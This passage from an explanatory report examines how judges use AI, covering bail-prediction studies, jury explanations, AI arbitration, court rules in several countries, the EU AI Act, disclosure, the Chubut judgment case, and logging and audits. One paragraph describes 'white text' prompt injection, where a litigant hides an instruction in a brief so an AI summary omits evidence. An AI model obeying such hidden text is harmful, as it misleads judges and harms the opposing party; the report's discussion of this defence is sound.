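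Human judges are also inconsistent. *Man and machine* cites studies in which the outcomes of randomly assigned asylum cases varied greatly between judges. In one large bail study, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it copied their general approach without their lapses. The researchers estimated that a model trained to predict defendants' behaviour could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%.

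These are simulations, and bail is an unusually favourable case for a machine. The judge has to predict whether a defendant will come back to court, and if the defendant is released, that prediction can be checked. Nobody can check in the same way whether a supermarket took reasonable care. In the Wisconsin trial, the algorithm also did worse than the judge, so the advantage depends on the tool and on the judge it is compared with.

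In the invented example, the judge who used AI was right in 888 cases out of 1,000, and the AI alone would have been right in 900. Anyone who insists on the human judge there must think that a person's consideration justifies twelve more wrong rulings. That view is easier to defend for prison sentences than for missing documents in debt claims, where an appeal or a second look can correct the mistake. A judge who could reliably tell when the AI was wrong would avoid the trade-off, as the best tenth of the bail judges apparently did.

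### When an explanation becomes advice on the verdict

Juries give no reasons, so a court can't test whether they reached a verdict themselves by asking them to explain it. It has to control what they hear. Here are four things an AI explanation might tell jurors about the man who says he mistook someone else's bicycle for his own:

| Explanation | What it leaves to the jury |
|---|---|
| "Theft requires that he meant to take something belonging to another person." | The facts and how the law applies to them |
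| "If you think he may really have believed it was his, you must find him not guilty." | The facts |
| "It is easy to mistake one black bicycle for another." | The facts, but with a push towards one side |
| "His account fits the evidence better." | Very little |

The first two explanations are assistance, but the third and fourth delegate the decision. The second connects a possible finding to a verdict, as a written route to verdict does, but does not suggest what to find. The third looks like common sense but is evidence that no witness gave, much like the leaking fridge example, and the fourth is advice on the verdict.

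English judges usually summarise the evidence for the jury, while many American states forbid judges to comment on it. In both systems, the lawyers hear what the judge says and can object.

A court could test an LLM's explanation of the law by changing the evidence it receives. For example, the court could give the LLM the same charge and the same law twice, once with testimony from a witness who saw the defendant cut a lock and once without it. If the explanation of theft changes, the LLM is responding to the evidence, and the court should reject the explanation. When an LLM drafts jury instructions, withholding the case file would prevent most such problems.

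Withholding the evidence from a chatbot that jurors can question would not work, because they would supply it themselves. A juror might ask, "He kept the bicycle for three weeks after his key didn't fit the lock. Is that theft?" Any direct answer would give the juror a verdict, even if every statement of law in it were correct. The chatbot would have to give only the legal test.

Sometimes even a statement of law decides the case. If both sides agree on what the defendants did and expected, as the Heathrow protesters and the prosecution partly did, the definition of "intent" may leave the jury with little to decide. Defining it is the judge's job, so the judge isn't taking over the jury's role. But a judge who copies the definition from an LLM without reasoning through it has delegated a decision that may settle the verdict.

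### Arbitration by consent

In arbitration, people agree to have their dispute settled by a private decision-maker they choose instead of a court, and they usually accept the result as final. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator, at first for construction disputes that the parties were willing to have decided on documents alone. The AI analyses the claims and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it takes effect.

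This arbitration system would count as delegation by most of the tests for judges, because the AI forms the first view and supplies the reasons, and the human reviewer sees its answer before reaching their own. But two building companies that choose the system know this in advance, and may reasonably prefer a cheap answer in weeks to a better-considered one in a year. If they are unhappy with the answer, they can choose a human arbitrator next time. Their dispute also sets no precedent.

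Consent matters even more because courts overturn arbitration decisions only on narrow grounds, and an ordinary mistake about the law is rarely enough. An AI error that an appeal court would correct in a judge's ruling might therefore stand in arbitration.

People can also agree to arbitration without knowing it, as many consumers and employees do when they accept a contract without reading the small print. If a company added an AI arbitrator to those terms, its customers would have agreed to it on paper, but not in the way the building companies did. Masina did not choose to have ChatGPT go through his payments, and defendants in criminal trials do not choose to be there.

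## Court rules, disclosure and remedies

People in an ordinary court case can't choose whether the judge uses AI, so they depend on the court's rules. Most courts that have written rules on AI agree that it may help and that a judge must decide. They differ much more on which tools judges may use and on whether the parties learn that a judge used one.

### England, New York and California

Judges in England and Wales work under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Judges and staff in New York's state courts follow the New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

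The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains both a rule and a standard on generative AI. Rule 10.430 requires every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must cover all use by court staff, but it covers judges' use only for work other than deciding cases. Standard 10.80 lists what judges "should" do if they use generative AI when deciding cases.

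| | England and Wales | New York | California, for judges deciding cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Summaries, presentations, emails, memos | First drafts of letters and policy memos, summaries, plain-language rewriting | No list |
| Tasks to avoid | Research the judge can't verify, legal analysis | Deciding cases, legal research and writing with general-purpose tools | Anything that unlawfully discriminates |
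| Tools | Any secure tool, on a work device | Only those on an official list, after training | No statewide list |
| Confidentiality | Nothing in a public chatbot that is not already public | No court filing in a public tool, even a public filing | No nonpublic information in a public tool |
| Checking | Check accuracy before use and always read the underlying documents | Review all output thoroughly and correct it | Take "reasonable steps" to verify, including work by staff |
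| Telling the parties | No general duty | No duty | Consider disclosure if the public will receive AI content |
| Enforcement | Personal responsibility, no stated penalty | Existing ethics rules, no stated penalty | Existing ethics code, no stated penalty |

The English duty to read the underlying documents is the strictest rule in the table. A judge who obeyed it would find the email about water by the freezer even if an AI timeline left it out. But in a case as large as Judge Rodriguez's voting-law trial, reading the documents would use up most of the time a summary saves. A busy judge therefore has a reason to skip the reading, and nobody else would know if they did.

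The English guidance also covers "white text", a trick that the other two texts don't mention. A person hides writing in a document, for example in white letters on a white page, so that a program reads it but a human reader does not. In the supermarket case, a dishonest litigant could hide an instruction to leave the repair record out of any summary. A judge who checked the summary only against the visible words of that side's brief might find nothing wrong.

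New York's courts are unusually strict about confidentiality. Staff may not paste even a public filing into a public chatbot, because a court might later seal the case and could not retrieve the text. The official list of approved AI products is mainly a security measure, and approval doesn't mean a product suits a particular task. In October 2025 the list included the free version of ChatGPT and a Microsoft chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. If the list changes slowly, judges can be left with secure tools that make more mistakes than the ones they could buy themselves.

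In California, the rules depend on who uses the AI. A research attorney in Los Angeles who uses AI to draft a tentative ruling is bound by the court's mandatory policy, while a judge who does the same is subject only to the advice in standard 10.80. The policy requires disclosure when a work for the public "consists entirely" of AI output, so changing one sentence by hand would be enough to avoid disclosure.

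On 9 October 2026, England's senior judges issued a second text, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), for the senior judges and officials who choose and test AI tools. Its central rule is that AI must not "determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion", as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). A judge must review and approve every output used in judicial work, and a single steering group oversees all tools and pilots. The pilots include document summaries and transcription, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). Judges already have secure versions of Microsoft Copilot, as the justice minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament in *Courts* (2025).

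Sir Colin Birss, the judge behind the statement, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He said that it did a task he was about to do himself, and that he knew the answer well enough to recognise an acceptable one. This test is sensible for a paragraph of settled law, but judges can't apply it to a summary of a file they haven't read.

### Broader and narrower limits elsewhere

US federal courts have only interim guidance on AI. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Senator Grassley that it sent the guidance to all federal courts on 31 July 2025, eleven days after the Mississippi order that named plaintiffs who were not in the case. FedScoop reports that the guidance allows AI use and covers buying tools and keeping them secure. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and leaves them to consider whether to disclose their use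 of AI.

The National Center for State Courts sorts courts' uses of AI by risk. It rates research on a reliable platform and internal drafting as moderate risk, and interpreting or applying the law in a way that could affect the outcome of a case as high risk. A single question can involve both research and interpretation, as when a judge asks an AI which cases hold that a shop must inspect its freezers every day.

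Quebec's courts reportedly set a narrower rule in joint guidelines in 2026. Judges may have AI reword text they wrote themselves, but may not use it to assess evidence, choose the outcome or produce reasons. This is clearer than a ban on "displacing" reasoning, but it is still uncertain how the rule applies when a judge gives an LLM six lines of notes and gets back three pages. Unless the notes contain every reason in those pages, the LLM has produced some of the reasons itself.

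In Australia, the Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines exclude even more on paper, but they do so by describing current practice, not by forbidding anything. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes them as stating that AI "is not presently used" for decisions or to prepare reasons. That statement could become untrue without any judge breaking a rule.

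In a 2025 ruling, Pakistan's Supreme Court allowed AI to support research and drafting, and called for guidelines on its use. Judges made many requests to JudgeGPT for substantive help, which shows why guidelines were needed in addition to a general principle.

Brazil's courts build many of their own AI tools, such as the supreme court's MARIA, which drafts case reports and summaries of rulings. Under Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in 2025, a judge who drafts a ruling with generative AI may choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The court can therefore find out that a judge used AI even if the parties never do. This rule is stronger than relying on the judge's memory, provided that judges use the court's tools instead of a chatbot on their own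 phones.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. Tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law, count as high-risk under the Act. Lawmakers thought these tools could significantly affect the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, and saw risks of bias, error and opacity.

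Purely ancillary tasks fall outside this category. The Act's preamble lists anonymising court decisions, communication between staff and administrative work as examples. A separate exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished or do only preparatory work, unless they profile people. Software that corrects the grammar of a finished ruling is probably exempt. An AI summary of the evidence is harder to classify, because it prepares for the judge's assessment but also helps interpret the facts.

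The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, build in automatic logs and design it so that people can oversee it. A court that uses one must:

- assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use;
- assign trained people to oversee it;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- inform the people whose cases it helps to decide.

People significantly affected by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties would settle much of the argument over disclosure in Europe, though they protect individuals and not companies.

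The classification covers general chatbots poorly because it depends on the purpose the supplier intended. A judge may paste a file into ordinary ChatGPT, but the supplier has not offered it as a system for courts. An organisation that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the supplier's duties, but one judge using a chatbot in private is unlikely to trigger this.

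The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these.

### Should judges tell the parties?

The main argument for disclosure is that parties can't challenge an influence they don't know about. If an AI timeline leaves out the email about the freezer, the shopper's lawyer can correct it only if she knows the timeline exists. The main argument against is that judges have never had to disclose their clerks' memos, which influence them too. The English guidance takes the second view, and judges who follow it are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

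Comparing AI tools to clerks helps opponents of disclosure less than it seems to. Under the American Bar Association's model code for judges, a judge may consult court staff privately, but a judge who wants written advice on the law from an outside expert must notify the parties first and let them respond. An AI tool resembles a clerk because the judge uses it in chambers, but it also resembles an outside expert because an outside company built it and nobody in chambers chose what it was trained on.

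The same model code forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own. This suggests drawing the line at whether an LLM has produced an analysis of the evidence that neither side has seen, rather than at whether the judge used AI at all. Such an analysis gives the parties something to respond to, whereas shortening a paragraph the judge wrote does not. ChatGPT's reconciliation of Masina's payments was an analysis of this kind. The judge disclosed it in the judgment, when Masina could answer only by appealing. Sending both sides the reconciliation a week earlier would have taken little effort, and either could have pointed out any payment that ChatGPT had matched wrongly.

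Rules for other people in the courtroom already draw distinctions of this kind. In October 2026, England's Civil Justice Council recommended that witnesses certify that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements, and that experts declare any such use in their reports. Lawyers would have no new duty to disclose AI use in their written arguments, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The council's remit did not cover judges, so an expert might have to declare that AI influenced a report, while a judge who relied on AI to assess that report would not have to disclose it.

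One reason to treat experts and judges differently is that an expert's opinion is evidence, while a judge has to give reasons that the losing side can attack. But that side can't tell from the reasons what an AI summary left out.

The New York State Unified Court System's *New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also permits lawyers to use AI without disclosing it if they check the result. At the Caribbean Court of Justice, people using the court need not disclose AI in every case but should do so if the court asks, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. A similar rule for judges would let a party who noticed something odd ask the court whether it had used AI.

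The parties could not tell from a label reading only "AI-assisted" whether AI had filled in a standard form or supplied the reasons for a ruling. In the first half of 2026, the administrative courts of Río Negro, a province of Argentina, produced 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI assistance, according to BarilocheOpina's *el 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026), and all of those would carry the same label. Another Argentine province, La Pampa, adopted a protocol in October 2026 requiring judges and officials to identify documents prepared with AI, as El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports.

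A disclosure would be more useful if it named the task, the documents the tool received and whether the judge had already decided. Few people would worry if a judge wrote, "AI wrote the history of the lawsuit from my notes," but if the judge wrote, "AI compared the payment records before I ruled," Masina would know exactly what to check.

### The pasted sentence in Chubut

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and stealing cash. The prosecution relied on security-camera footage and on an expert who had compared the footage with the man and his car. The defence had objected to both. The sentence "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste" appeared, apparently by mistake, just above the part of the written judgment that rejected these objections.

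The defence had not raised this in its appeal, but the appeal judges noticed the sentence as they read the judgment. On 15 October 2025 they annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial. They explain why in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025). The trial judge had not disclosed what he asked the chatbot to do, so nobody could trace his reasoning. The passage contained people's names, which suggested that he had not protected their data. He had also signed the judgment without noticing the chatbot's sentence, so his review had been poor at best.

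The appeal judges assessed this under the province's rules, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which require human control and forbid judges to delegate decisions to AI. They thought the judge had probably delegated this decision.

The sentence is weaker evidence of delegation than they made it. The word "re-edited" suggests that the judge may have given the chatbot his own text to polish, and he had already announced the verdict in court, with a brief mention of the two objections. More troubling, one of the appeal judges, Martín Zacchino, noticed that the passage describes the footage as having been shown at the trial, although the prosecution never played it. The chatbot may have invented this, or the trial judge may have made the mistake himself.

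Prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The judges held that an appeal court reviews the reasons in a judgment, not the tools used to produce them. The province's AI rules bind judges, but breaking them does not void a judgment unless it seriously violates a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The judges also held that deliberation is secret, so a judge need not account for the materials he used or rejected. They sent the case to a new panel to decide the defence's original complaints. The judges did not discuss the footage in their ruling.

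The highest court had good reason to require more than a leftover sentence before annulling a conviction, because victims and witnesses would have had to go through another trial. The Esquel judges admitted that they would never have discovered the use of AI without that sentence. Under their approach, courts would therefore have caught a judge who asked for help with wording and forgot to delete the evidence, but not one who let AI decide the case and deleted it.

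But the highest court requires defendants to show that AI caused concrete harm, which they can hardly do when only the judge knows how he used it and he doesn't have to tell them. The court also insisted that human control must be real, critical and complete before the judgment, but its ruling gives a party almost no way to find out whether it was. The ruling also leaves open what should happen if AI did influence the reasoning, a question raised in *Listo para copiar y pegar*, Diario Río Negro's commentary on the case.

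Colombia's Constitutional Court had an easier case in 2024 and accepted a judge's use of generative AI under certain conditions. Giammalva Bonfigli's *Copiar y pegar* contrasts this decision with the Esquel annulment. The judge had printed his questions and ChatGPT's answers in his ruling, which protected him as well as the parties. The court concluded that he had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT.

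### Appeals, recusal and complaints

A party who suspects that a judge relied too heavily on AI has three main routes. The details vary between countries, but the usual requirements are these:

| Route | What the party must show | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | An error of law or fact, or an unfair procedure, that mattered to the result | A corrected ruling or a new trial |
| Recusal | Facts that would make a reasonable observer doubt the judge's impartiality | A different judge |
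| Complaint | Misconduct by the judge | Discipline, while the ruling stands |

On appeal, the use of AI matters much less than the error it caused. It is easy to prove that a cited case was invented, but the order may still stand if real law supports it, as happened in the South African dispute over school fees. An appeal court in Azul, Argentina, annulled a family court ruling in 2026 because it rested on false citations, according to Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia*. In the supermarket case, the shopper's best ground of appeal would be the email itself. Her lawyer could argue that no judge who had considered the email could have ended the case without a trial, and would not need to prove that an AI timeline omitted it.

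Recusal is harder to obtain, because using a chatbot doesn't show that a judge favours either side. A party would have a better argument if the judge had asked an LLM who should win before hearing both sides, though the judge might only have been preparing. Even in the Mississippi schools case, the invented material was only part of the reason the Fifth Circuit ordered a change of judge.

A disciplinary complaint can lead to punishment for carelessness that did not affect a case's result, but the outcome depends on what the complainants allege. In November 2026 the council that disciplines judges in Chubut shelved a complaint against Carlos Richeri, the judge in the Esquel case. Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) lists the allegations, which included selling courses online and improper posts on social media but not his use of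 AI. The decision therefore gives no guidance on whether pasting a chatbot's words into a judgment is misconduct.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can look up the cases a ruling cites, and can find out whether a California court adopted a policy by the 15 December 2025 deadline or whether a product is on New York's list. A court's IT department can see which tools people opened on its computers and whether they uploaded a sealed document.

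Compliance with the most important rules is the hardest to verify, because no outsider can confirm that a judge read the underlying documents, checked a summary against them or reached a view before asking for a draft. The rules are still worth having, since most judges presumably try to follow them and a clerk can point to a clear rule when a judge is in a hurry. But a court can't cite them as proof that its judges are making their own decisions.

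Source links would help a little. If a ruling linked each factual finding to a page of the record, both sides could check the findings within hours. In Chubut, a link from the passage about the footage to the trial record would have exposed the mistake. The parties would still have to search for anything the ruling leaves out.

### Logs and recorded views

A usage log records the judge's prompts, the documents the tool received, its answers and the time of each. It could show whether a judge asked for a list of cases or for a decision, and whether the tool's draft came before or after the judge's notes. It can't show what the judge thought of the answer, and it misses anything typed into a private phone. Strict monitoring of the court's tool might lead judges to use their phones instead.

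The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. The false citation in the Mississippi injunction came to light a year after the judge issued it. A court could keep logs until the time for appeals has run out.

Access to the logs is a harder problem, because prompts can reveal a judge's doubts about a case, and a government with access to them could put pressure on judges. One solution would be to seal the logs and let a judge from another court open the relevant part when a party points to something concrete, such as an invented case or chatbot text left in the judgment. In Chubut, the outside judge could have seen in minutes whether the trial judge had pasted his own reasoning into the chatbot or asked it to supply the reasoning. This would require a narrow exception to the secrecy of deliberation.

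Of these safeguards, only recording a provisional view measures the AI's influence directly. Suppose a court's software withholds the AI's recommendation in 200 randomly chosen motions until the judge has entered a view. If the judge initially disagrees with the AI in 40 of them and switches to its answer in 20 of those, its influence is 50%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a judge who rarely switches from one who nearly always does.

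The record is useful only if judges fill it in honestly. If lawyers could demand to see it, many judges would write "undecided" every time. A court would probably do better to keep individual entries confidential and publish totals for groups of judges. It would also need to stop judges from treating the entry as a formality, for instance by asking for the main reason as well as the result.

### Auditing a sample of rulings

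Audits can find errors that nobody has complained about. Reviewers take a random sample of closed cases, read each complete file without knowing whether the judge used AI, and compare their findings with the ruling. The audit of debt cases in Los Angeles worked much like this and found defects that the court had missed before it had any AI tool. An audit of AI-assisted rulings should therefore include some that judges wrote without AI, so that the court doesn't blame the software for mistakes its judges have always made.

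An audit sample doesn't have to be enormous, but finding no errors in a small one is weaker evidence than it seems. If Río Negro's courts audited 150 of their 3,461 AI-assisted rulings and found no serious error, the true rate of serious error could still be as high as 2%, or about 69 rulings in six months. The audit would take 105 hours if three people reviewed each file and each needed 14 minutes, the time law students needed per case in Los Angeles. Many files would take far longer than a debt claim, but a court could start with the routine cases in which judges use AI most.

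Auditors should also be able to reopen a case when they find a serious mistake. Most of the debtors whom the Los Angeles court should have protected had never responded to the lawsuits against them, so they were unlikely to appeal, and reporting an error rate would not get their money back.
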